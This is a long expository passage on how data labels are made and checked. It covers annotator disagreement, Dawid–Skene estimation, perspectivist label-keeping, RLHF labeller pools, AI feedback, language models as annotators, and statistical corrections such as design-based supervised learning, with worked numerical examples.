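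The managers took three tools further, the three whose labels came from experts' opinions. They thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve it. They could also tolerate false alarms from the chest tool, since it only changed the order in which radiologists looked at X-rays. Label quality was therefore only one consideration, but the managers could weigh it properly only once they knew how the labels were made.

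Project teams can avoid some of these problems by letting experts see everything they would see at work. Later evidence, such as a biopsy, can replace or check the experts' judgments when it is available. This is expensive, and no later test can establish the correct answer for bone age.

### Annotators' beliefs and backgrounds

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) studied how annotators' beliefs affect their labels. The study recruited 641 people to rate how offensive and how racist each of 15 posts was, then answer questions about themselves. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing.

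The annotators' beliefs predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts better than their race did. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. The correlation was 0.53 for the belief that hate speech does harm and −0.44 for conservative politics. Black annotators gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators gave them 3.59, but the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. Recruiting members of the affected group would therefore have changed the labels less than selecting annotators by their beliefs.

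Sap and colleagues also ran a study closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. The associations for anti-Black posts were in the same direction but weaker. They then found that Perspective API, a popular system for detecting toxic language, gave anti-Black posts scores closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs.

Whether annotators who deny that racial prejudice exists make a label worse depends on what the label is meant to measure. They are poor judges of which posts express that prejudice, but leaving them out would bias a platform's estimate of what share of Americans would find a post offensive.

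Annotators' backgrounds can also affect labels for sentiment, which is usually less controversial than racism. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) had 886 American crowdworkers re-rate 500 short clips from the MOSEI dataset, which show people talking to a camera. They then tested three models trained on the original labels. Between tests, they changed only how much weight each age and gender group had in the test labels.

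| Weighting of the new annotators | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most similar to the original labels | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Matched to the US population | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Least similar to the original labels | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |

The table shows how often each model correctly classified clips as positive or negative. The paper's headline figure, a difference of over 4.5 percentage points, comes from MulT, whose accuracy fell 4.9 points between the best and worst weightings. This is an extreme case, because a program searched for the weightings that put the labels closest to the originals and furthest from them. Weighting to match the US population changed accuracy by only about a point. Age also had a small effect on individual ratings, with an annotator ten years older rating clips about 0.045 higher on a scale from −3 to 3.

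The choice of annotators affected which model scored best. On the original labels, MAG-XLNet scored 86.1% and the older MulT 79.1%, but MulT was slightly ahead on the new labels matched to the population. MulT was also ahead with the weighting most similar to the original labels, so annotator demographics probably do not explain the reversal. MAG-XLNet may have learned quirks of the original labels, which came from only three annotators per clip.

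Other studies disagree about how much annotators' demographics matter. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 labels from 1,484 people who matched the US population by sex, age and race, and found that background played a significant role. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* reports few significant differences between men and women. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to the tweets themselves. Ethnicity had a significant effect, but gender and age did not. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar attributes explained a limited part of the variation between annotators.

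These findings conflict less than they seem to. In a large dataset, even a tiny average difference can be statistically significant, and a difference that is large for one kind of post can disappear in an average over all posts. People with similar backgrounds also disagree. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), three research assistants, all native English speakers in related fields, differed substantially over the emotions in a novel. Researchers concerned about annotators' opinions should probably ask about them directly, since a demographically balanced group may not have balanced views.

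### Who labels preferences for language models

Chatbot developers face the same choice of labellers when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a language model and label the one they prefer. A supervised model called a reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

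In 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. As Högberg and colleagues note, its developers warned that these contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use the models or be affected by them.

Anthropic also published details of its labellers that year. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), all were in the United States, about 68% were white, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and over 70% had a university education. For Claude 3, Anthropic instead said it worked with several data work platforms, which recruit and manage the workers, and it made a similar statement for Claude 4. These statements describe how the work is organised but give little information about whose preferences the models learn.

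Some newer research datasets are documented much more openly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The vendor's rates ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The annotators followed their own opinions rather than a rubric, so the labels are descriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense.

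Who should apply the labels depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. In the first, extension, they apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could handle. In the second, evidence, they help establish some fact, such as whether an answer breaks a rule against financial advice. In the third, authority, they have the right to decide how the system should behave, much as voters do. A small group that agrees with the designers suits the first role but would be hard to defend in the third. Anthropic's 2022 project fits the second. It did not filter workers by their agreement, because the researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

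Annotators may also record preferences they don't actually hold. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey questions when they have no opinion or make one up on the spot. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This result shows that the verdicts depend heavily on who counts as a reliable annotator, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining labels are right, because removing annotators also changes the mix of opinions.

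Even careful labellers with firm preferences will disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long.

### Measuring agreement

Projects usually begin by measuring how much their annotators disagree. For two annotators, the standard measure is Cohen's kappa. It has the same formula as Fleiss' kappa but calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label.

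Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 comments, and each marks ten as toxic. They agree that five are toxic and that 85 are not, so their observed agreement is 90%. If they had chosen their ten comments at random, both would say "toxic" 10% × 10% = 1% of the time and "not toxic" 90% × 90% = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of annotators. It allows for missing labels and can treat a disagreement between −3 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. Ding and colleagues got an alpha just under 0.5 for the new sentiment ratings they collected, and they consider that good for crowdsourced labels of this kind.

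None of these statistics identifies the cause of a disagreement. Ana and Ben's κ would be 0.44 whether Ben had been careless with ten comments or he and Ana had different ideas of what is toxic.

### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method

The simplest way to get a single label is to take a majority vote. Suppose there is one right answer and each of five annotators finds it 80% of the time, independently of the others. At least three of them will then be right 94% of the time.

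A majority vote is less useful when annotators make the same mistakes. If most people misread a particular kind of example, so that each annotator has a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority of five will be right about 32% of the time, and adding more annotators would make this worse. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) warns of such cases, where the people who know the answer are a minority.

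A majority vote also treats a careful annotator and a careless one alike. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the annotators' reliability and the true labels together, without needing any correct answers to start from. For toxic comments, it works as follows:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess at each comment's true label.
2. Estimate from these guesses how often each annotator marks toxic comments as toxic, and how often they mark harmless ones as toxic.
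3. Use those rates, and the share of comments that seem to be toxic, to calculate the probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

An annotator who marks every comment as toxic soon has little influence, because their answer is the same whether or not the comment is toxic. Later methods also estimate how difficult each example is.

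The basic method assumes that every comment has one true label and that, given this label, annotators make their mistakes independently. If most annotators share a mistake, the method may rate the few who avoided it as unreliable. It will also rate someone as unreliable if their idea of toxicity differs from everyone else's, however carefully they work.

### A model of where labels come from

Chew and colleagues put the three sources of labelling error that they distinguish into an equation. For annotator i, example j and occasion t, they write

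Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

Y_ijt is the annotator's tendency to give the correct label, not the label itself. A second formula turns this tendency into a probability that rises towards 1 as Y_ijt increases.

μ_j stands for the true label of the example, to which the other terms add error. For the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth", the true label is "true".

β_j is the effect of the example's difficulty, which is the same for everyone. Chew and colleagues give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk.

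ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency. Someone without medical training will keep making mistakes about vitamin D.

σ_ijt is a momentary slip. An annotator who correctly marks the claim about Venus as true in the morning might mark it false when tired in the afternoon.

Suppose Y is the log-odds of a correct label. A good annotator has a Y of 3 on an easy example (a 95% chance of a correct label) and 1 on a hard one (73%). A weaker annotator with a ρ of −1 has a Y of 2 on the easy example (88%) and 0 on the hard one (50%). Tests on easy examples may therefore not reveal who will struggle with hard ones.

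The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Shorter sessions reduce slips, and training or screening can reduce an annotator's stable errors. Hard examples need clearer guidelines or more context. Collecting more labels averages out slips. It also averages out differences between annotators if these go in different directions, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

μ_j and β_j are both properties of the example, so the labels alone aren't enough to determine how much of a score comes from each. To fit the model to data, Chew and colleagues treat a consensus label as the truth and estimate what makes annotators depart from it.

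### One truth or several

For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues replace the shared truth μ_j with a separate one for each annotator:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij.

The new term, δ_ij, is a stable difference in how annotator i interprets example j. It is easy to confuse with ρ_i because both make an annotator repeatedly disagree with other people. Chew and colleagues separate them by asking annotators to review their own labels. An annotator who considers sarcasm offensive but keeps missing it in remarks like "Whatever you say, boss" will reject their own label on review, so the label was an error (ρ_i). An annotator who understood the sarcasm but finds it harmless will stand by the label (δ_ij).

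To test whether a task has one truth or several, annotators also judge one another's labels. The model for these judgements is

log-odds that judge k accepts labeller i's answer on example j = α + uᵢ + vₖ + wⱼ + zᵢₖ.

α is a baseline, u reflects how acceptable a labeller's answers generally are, v reflects how lenient a judge is, w reflects how easily people accept answers on that example, and z reflects how well a particular labeller and judge understand each other. If w varies far more than the other terms, people are probably trying to find the same answer and struggling with the same cases. If u and z vary far more than w, this suggests that annotators have stable interpretations that some colleagues share and others don't.

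Chew and colleagues tried this on VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of statements. Four annotators decided whether the first statement in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether each answer and explanation, including their own, made sense, without knowing who had written it.

A typical answer had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between examples, 0.23 between pairs of people and 0.02 between labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having individual truths, because judges differed so much and some pairs consistently agreed or disagreed. But the variances for labellers and pairs are both well below the variance for examples, which isn't the pattern that would indicate individual truths in their test. The large variance between judges may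 only mean that some were stricter than others, which could also happen if there were one truth, so the result looks mixed.

Their other analyses offer somewhat better support. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous examples had about nine times the odds of an error. This result is partly circular, because an example counted as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it. When they counted only answers that annotators later rejected themselves, the odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous examples. So annotators tended to stand by their answers on the examples that divided them, as one would expect if their interpretations were different but stable.

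With only four annotators, estimates of how much people vary are very uncertain. The data are also of little use for studying slips caused by tiredness, because nobody labelled the pairs a second time. The two "trials" in the analysis were two ways of scoring the same labels. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators might agree because they use the same shortcut or had the same training, so the test can support the idea of several truths but not prove it.

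### Five annotators split three to two

Suppose three of five annotators label the comment "You people never learn" as abusive and the other two label it as not abusive. What the model should learn depends on why they disagreed.

The split may be an error. Perhaps the guidelines treat any insult to immigrants as abusive, the earlier messages show that the comment is about immigrants, and two annotators didn't read them. The right training label is then "abusive", or 1, but a majority of three to two is weak evidence for it. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and each annotator is right 80% of the time, the two dissenting votes cancel two of the majority's votes. That leaves one vote, so the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single annotator. The Dawid–Skene method could even favor the minority's label. If it estimated that the two dissenters were right 95%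 of the time and the other three 70%, it would put the probability of "not abusive" at about 97%. Someone who read the earlier messages could settle the matter with less work.

The comment may instead be ambiguous. If the earlier messages are gone, nobody can tell whether "you people" means immigrants or the directors of a football club. A project could then train the model on a soft label of 0.6, the share of annotators who chose "abusive". If p is the model's predicted probability of that label, the usual training loss is

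−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.6. With a label of 1, the loss would be −log p, which pushes the model towards complete confidence. Putting five copies of the comment into the training data, three with one label and two with the other, has the same effect as the soft label. However, five votes give only a rough estimate. By a standard calculation, the share in a much larger group could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

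The annotators may also have different values. All five may agree that the comment is about immigrants and on what it means, but three consider it abusive and two consider it blunt but acceptable. A soft label of 0.6 then describes the people who happened to take part, and recruiting others could change it to 0.3 or 0.9. The project should record who gave each label, so that the model can learn to predict the answers of different people or groups. It might predict, for instance, that 90% of immigrants and 50% of other readers would find the comment abusive. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out that modelling individuals requires enough labels from each person, as well as information about them. The platform would still have to decide whose opinion should count.

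A project can often find out which explanation is right by asking the annotators again. People who overlooked the earlier messages will usually change their answer after reading them. Those who found the comment ambiguous may also change their answer, in either direction. Those who disagreed about values will probably repeat their first answer and be able to defend it.

### Keeping all the labels

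Most datasets contain only the winning label, which makes it impossible to check why people disagreed. Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that researchers should keep the differences between people's labels and use them in training and evaluation. She calls these differences human label variation, a term that does not assume anyone made a mistake. Ambiguity, differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers can produce this variation.

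Cabitza and colleagues make a similar case under the name "perspectivism". In its weak form, a project collects many labels for each example but still combines them into one, while in its strong form the project keeps all of them for training and testing. They argue that the disagreements contain useful information about borderline cases, and that taking a majority vote means presenting the larger group's opinion as if it were objective.

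The majority label may also reflect the judgments of few of the annotators. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists each diagnosed 427 images. The radiologists agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.76, but none matched the majority on more than 89% of the images. In a study of emotion recognition, annotators on average agreed with the majority less than half the time. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) reports that majority votes leave out some annotators' perspectives more often than others'.

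Training labels don't have to be reduced to one answer per example, even when the final decision needs one, such as whether a platform removes a comment or a hospital calls a patient back. Suppose two of five radiologists see a tumour in a scan. A majority vote would label the scan "healthy", and the model would learn to ignore whatever the two had noticed. If the hospital keeps all five labels, it can train a model to predict the share of radiologists who would see a tumour, and call back every patient whose predicted share is above 20%. It can later lower that threshold without relabelling any scans. However, the predicted share is not the probability of cancer, and the hospital would need biopsies to find out how the two are related.

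The other reply, that some labels are mistakes, is harder to answer. In the VariErr data, a typical annotator later rejected about 7% of their own answers. Keeping every label would preserve these errors and could treat carelessness as a point of view. Cabitza and colleagues list separating error from subjectivity as one of the unsolved problems of their approach. If a project has detailed guidelines that everyone is meant to follow, there is good reason to correct a label that breaks them, whatever the annotator believes. Keeping the original label may still be useful, since a rule that many annotators break in the same way may be badly written.

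Keeping all the labels is also of little use if there are only two or three per example. Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators for a question with two possible answers, to distinguish a clear majority from chance. For 10,000 examples, that means 120,000 labels, compared with 30,000 for three annotators each. A cheaper option is to collect many labels for a small part of the data. Ding and colleagues spent about $750 on the new ratings of their 500 complete video clips and recommend collecting many labels for a sample of any large subjective dataset.

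## Using language models to apply labels

Most projects cannot afford to pay a dozen people to label every example, and many now use a language model instead. A researcher writes a definition, such as "a post is negative if it criticises the railway", and a program sends it to the model with each post in turn and stores the answers. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviews 93 papers on labelling text this way for social science. Of these, 85 recommend the method, at least under some conditions, but more than half of those 85 do not address checking the model's labels.

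### The prompt as the instruction sheet

The prompt replaces the annotators' guidelines. An annotator who is unsure whether a complaint about ticket prices counts as criticism of the railway can ask a team leader, but a model will usually pick a label without asking, so the researcher may never find out that the definition was unclear.

Using a model also has advantages. It doesn't get tired, and the way it applies a category doesn't shift over four weeks as the web-page experts' did. If a platform changes its definition of hateful speech, it can relabel every old post by running the model with a new prompt instead of paying people to reread them. But this consistency lasts only as long as the model is available. Egami and Shin (2026) point out in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that developers will soon retire many of today's best models, which will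 make it hard for other researchers to reproduce the labels.

A model can also give the same wrong label every time. Suppose the label is meant to show whether the commuter was criticising the railway, and a model labels her post "Brilliant service again" as positive. Five more runs will probably give the same label, since Reiter and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same prompt nearly always agree. Five people might have disagreed, and the researcher would then have known to look at the post again. If the dataset has 300 posts like this one, the model may well get them all wrong.

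Errors of this kind do the most damage when a researcher compares groups. Suppose two railway companies each have 1,000 posts, and 300 of each company's posts are negative. Company A's passengers complain in plain words, and the model finds all 300 complaints. Company B's passengers are more sarcastic, and the model misses 80 of theirs. The model labels 1,920 of the 2,000 posts (96%) correctly, but its labels give 30% negative posts for A and 22% for B, a difference that would be statistically significant on a standard test.

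*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) uses "bias" in this sense, to mean prediction errors that are not random. The language models of that time were also not very accurate. When compared with experts' labels, ChatGPT had an average F1 score of 0.414, while a simpler supervised model averaged 0.542. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Accuracy has improved a great deal since then, but the railway example shows that a very accurate model can still mislead.

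### How the choice of model and prompt can change a result

Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, and counted an error whenever the conclusions differed.

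Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and a difference in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Weighting the two kinds of case equally gives an overall error rate of (26% + 32% + 4%) / 2, or about 31%. The error rate was about 50% for the smallest models and 53% for random labels.

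A researcher who wanted a particular answer could do much more harm. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. These figures are for a search through 90 or more combinations, including some with very weak models. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses where there was none.

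The 31% also needs careful interpretation. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones did better, although the gains were shrinking. Some of the errors may also be artefacts of the method, which counted a difference as real if its p-value with human labels was below 0.05. Two nearly identical results could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they also occurred when differences were clear. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues dropped the texts on which annotators disagreed, and a researcher with a new dataset can't avoid ambiguous texts so easily.

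Two common reassurances, a high F1 score and close agreement among people, turned out to be weak. In one task, labels from a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely.

In a regression to predict the errors, the style of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. This doesn't show that the wording is unimportant, because the whole regression explained only 15% of the variation and held accuracy constant, and a better prompt would presumably help mostly by improving accuracy. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before they see any results, and report every combination they tried. That would make it harder to search deliberately for a combination that gives a desired result, though an honest researcher could still pick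 a bad one in advance.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Researchers often justify a model's labels by how well they match the annotators' majority vote, but a match of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a person would match it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each annotator in turn. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each example, whether that person's label or the model's agrees better with the remaining people's labels.

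Suppose Ana and the model do equally well on 80 of 100 posts, the model does better on 12 and Ana does better on 8. The model is then at least as good as Ana on 92 posts, and she is at least as good as the model on 88. That 4-point lead could easily be luck. But the test includes an allowance for the model because it is so much cheaper, and with 10 points added, its result against Ana is statistically significant. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests, and the model passes if its result is significant against at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 10 points against crowd workers and 20 against experts, who cost more. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

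On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some way of prompting it. Results also varied within datasets. When rating photographs of skin lesions, models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets where different people labelled different examples. The test draws three human labels for each example, swaps one for the model's label, and measures Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the data show that disagreement (1 minus alpha) has grown by less than a tenth. On a set of restaurant reviews, people had an alpha of 0.72, so alpha had to stay above about 0.69 after the swap. All 11 models tested on these reviews passed, and each raised alpha to between 0.77 and 0.79.

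Models did much worse on other tasks. On a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in the most successful model lowered it to 0.61. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Labeling sentiment in reviews seems to be one of the easier tasks, and passing there is little evidence that a model would pass on a different one.

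Omar and colleagues had known correct labels for one set of images, so they could check the test's results against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. The test is less informative when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that labelled at random sometimes passed when alpha among the human labellers was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

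Both tests reward agreement with the larger group. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, the ideal labeller under their test always gives the majority's answer. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different views and found that a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per example from each group.

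Baumann and colleagues also found that models which passed the test of Calderon and colleagues could still lead to wrong conclusions. The test measures how often a model agrees with people, but a comparison between groups also depends on how the disagreements are spread across the groups. The model in the railway example would probably do well on the test, since it is wrong about only one post in 25.

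### A task where models trailed experts

Models may do worst where experts would struggle to write down what they are looking for. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score model-written research proposals, then tested whether other models could tell which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 results, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would be right 77% of the time.

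Reaching even this much agreement took the researchers some work. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussion, and 68% afterwards among the preferences that researchers felt strongly about. It reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. The comparison therefore covers the clearest cases, and a typical pair of proposals would probably be harder for people as well.

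There were only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The scores are precise enough to show that Fable 5 trailed the estimated human score, but not to rank the models against one another. Baig and colleagues found signs that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, which may explain some of the failures. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

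### AI feedback

People also label data for RLHF by choosing between two answers, and developers have handed part of this work to models. In AI feedback, people write a set of principles and a model uses them to decide which answer is better. Anthropic described an early version, called "constitutional AI", in 2022. A model received a question, two answers and a principle from the list, and its probability of choosing each answer became the label. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these labels, as developers do with human preferences in ordinary RLHF. It used the labels to make its model less harmful, but still relied on people to label which answers were helpful.

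This moves the power to define labels from a crowd of labellers to whoever writes the principles. If the principles are published, anyone can read them and object, which was Röttger and colleagues' argument for prescriptive instructions. The private preferences of 40 contractors are much harder to object to.

Principles leave a lot to the labelling model's judgement. Suppose a user asks which common medicines are dangerous together, and the principle is to prefer the answer less likely to help somebody cause harm. One answer lists the combinations and the other is a refusal. The list could help a poisoner, but it could also stop a carer from making a fatal mistake. The principle doesn't specify how to weigh these possibilities, so the choice depends on the labelling model's habits, which may favour the same kind of answer in thousands of similar comparisons. The reward model then learns a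 rule that nobody wrote. A developer can look for such rules by having people apply the same principles to a random sample of the comparisons and checking where their labels differ from the labelling model's.

### Correcting a model's labels with a random sample

A random sample of human labels can do more than reveal a model's errors. If the aim is to estimate a share or compare groups, it can also correct for them. The method goes by the name "design-based supervised learning", and in its simplest form it works like this:

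1. A model labels every example.
2. The researcher draws a random sample, and people label it without seeing the model's answers.
3. For each example in the sample, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human one.
4. The average of these differences, added to the model's overall result, gives the corrected estimate.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts and calls 40% of them negative. Annotators then label a random 500, with these results:

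| | Negative to annotators | Not negative to annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative to the model | 150 | 50 |
| Not negative to the model | 10 | 290 |

With "negative" as 1 and "not negative" as 0, the annotators' label minus the model's is −1 for the 50 posts that only the model labeled negative, +1 for the 10 that only the annotators labeled negative, and 0 for the rest. The average difference is (10 − 50) / 500 = −0.08, or −8 percentage points, so the corrected share is 40% − 8 points = 32%.

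The estimate is uncertain because a different sample of 500 posts would have given a slightly different correction. The differences have a variance of 60/500 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error is the square root of 0.1136/500, or about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval is about 3 points either way, from 29% to 35%.

The annotators called 160 of the 500 posts negative, which is also 32%, but the model's labels made the estimate more precise. An estimate from the annotators' 500 labels alone would have a margin of about 4 points. A random sample may happen to contain too many negative posts, and the model's labels for all 10,000 help to correct for that. To get a margin of 3 points without the model, the annotators would have had to label about 960 posts.

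A worse model can cancel this advantage. If the model and the annotators had disagreed on 150 of the 500 posts, with the same average difference, the margin would have been almost 5 points, and the researcher would have done better without the model. The full method reduces this risk by training a second, smaller model to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the post, then using these predictions in place of the language model's raw labels.

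The same idea extends to comparisons and regressions. Let g be the prediction for a post, Y its human label, and π the probability that the post enters the sample. R is 1 if the post did enter the sample and 0 if it didn't. Each post then gets the corrected label

g + (R/π)(Y − g).

In the example, g is the model's label and π is 500/10,000 = 0.05, so each post in the sample represents 20 posts. A post that only the model called negative gets a corrected label of 1 − 20 = −19, and one that only the annotators called negative gets 20. These labels are useless for describing a single post, but they add up correctly: 4,000 − 50 × 20 + 10 × 20 = 3,200, which is 32% of 10,000. A researcher can use them in a regression like ordinary labels. In the comparison of the two railways, the correction would mainly affect company B, because the annotators would find complaints there that the model had missed.

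*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, makes no assumption about the model's errors, which may be systematic. It requires the researcher to know each post's chance of entering the sample, and every post's chance must be above zero. These chances can differ between posts. For example, a researcher could sample 10% of long posts and 2% of short ones, then count each sampled long post 10 times and each sampled short one 50 times.

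### Is the model worth using at all?

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares two related methods, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. It reports that no general formula shows when using a language model with either method works better than collecting more expert labels.

Baumann and colleagues compared human labels alone with several ways of adding a model's labels, including design-based supervised learning and a similar correction called confidence-driven inference. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels led to false differences 30–38% of the time, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels alone. The corrections also reduced this rate sharply, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. That gap exaggerates their weakness, because a method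 that reports differences too readily will also find most of the real ones. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

This is discouraging for researchers who hoped to save money, and it seems to conflict with the 10,000-post example, where using the model helped as much as 460 extra labels. The difference is probably due to label quality, since the model in the example agrees with the annotators on 88% of posts, while many of the models and tasks in the study did much worse. Researchers can check whether a model helps by using their sample to calculate the margin with and without it.

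The correction also depends on the sample being random. In *proxymate*, which describes the software Meta uses to check its proxies, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) warn that problems with the sample carry over to the correction. For example, platforms often have many human labels for reported posts. A model's errors on those posts may differ greatly from its errors on ordinary ones, so a correction based on them could make the overall estimate worse. Weighting can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample, but for one scam classifier at Meta, the sample was too unrepresentative to correct fully.

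Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting an adequate proxy increases its error. If the model's true average error were zero, a sample of 500 would still suggest a correction of a point or two by chance, and applying it would only add noise. It therefore makes sense to examine the sample before deciding whether to apply a correction. The sample is still worth collecting, because without one nobody would know that the model was adequate.

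Even when everything works, the correction recovers the annotators' label, not the target construct. The 32% estimates the share of the 10,000 posts that the annotators would call negative if they read them all. If the annotators and the model both take "Brilliant service again" as praise, the difference for that post is zero and the method corrects nothing. Labelling 5,000 posts by hand would narrow the interval to less than a point either way, but it would still be an interval for the share the annotators would call negative.

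### When the human labels contain errors

Annotators don't always give the label that the project's rules call for. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with this by adding expert review. A model labels everything, annotators label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses those to correct the model's.

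Suppose an expert reviews 125 of the 500 posts, chosen at random. The expert finds 10 negative posts that the annotators had missed and rejects 5 that they had labeled negative. The second correction is (10 − 5) / 125, or +4 points, so the estimate becomes 40% − 8 + 4 = 36%. The interval is wider than before because the second correction is estimated from only 125 posts.

The method assumes that the expert gives the right label and that the researcher knows each post's chance of review. Annotators may be biased, and their mistakes need not be independent. The expert may review more of the posts on which annotators disagreed, but also needs to review some of the posts on which they agreed, chosen at random. Many projects send only the disagreements to an expert, so nobody discovers the posts on which both annotators made the same mistake.

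Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments labeled by crowd workers. The 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time. The typical error was 10–17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, as long as the annotators' labels carried some useful information. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams define the right answer as the label that the review procedure would produce, and they say that treating this label as an objective fact requires a further assumption.

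### Several models and no trusted labels

Egami and Shin do without trusted labels altogether. They combine three or more imperfect labellers, which can be different language models, and work out each one's error rates from how often they agree. The idea is related to the Dawid–Skene method.

A simplified case shows why three are enough. Suppose each model is equally likely to be wrong about negative posts and about other posts, and the models make their mistakes independently. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Writing r for 2p − 1, this works out as

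agreement = (1 + r₁r₂) / 2.

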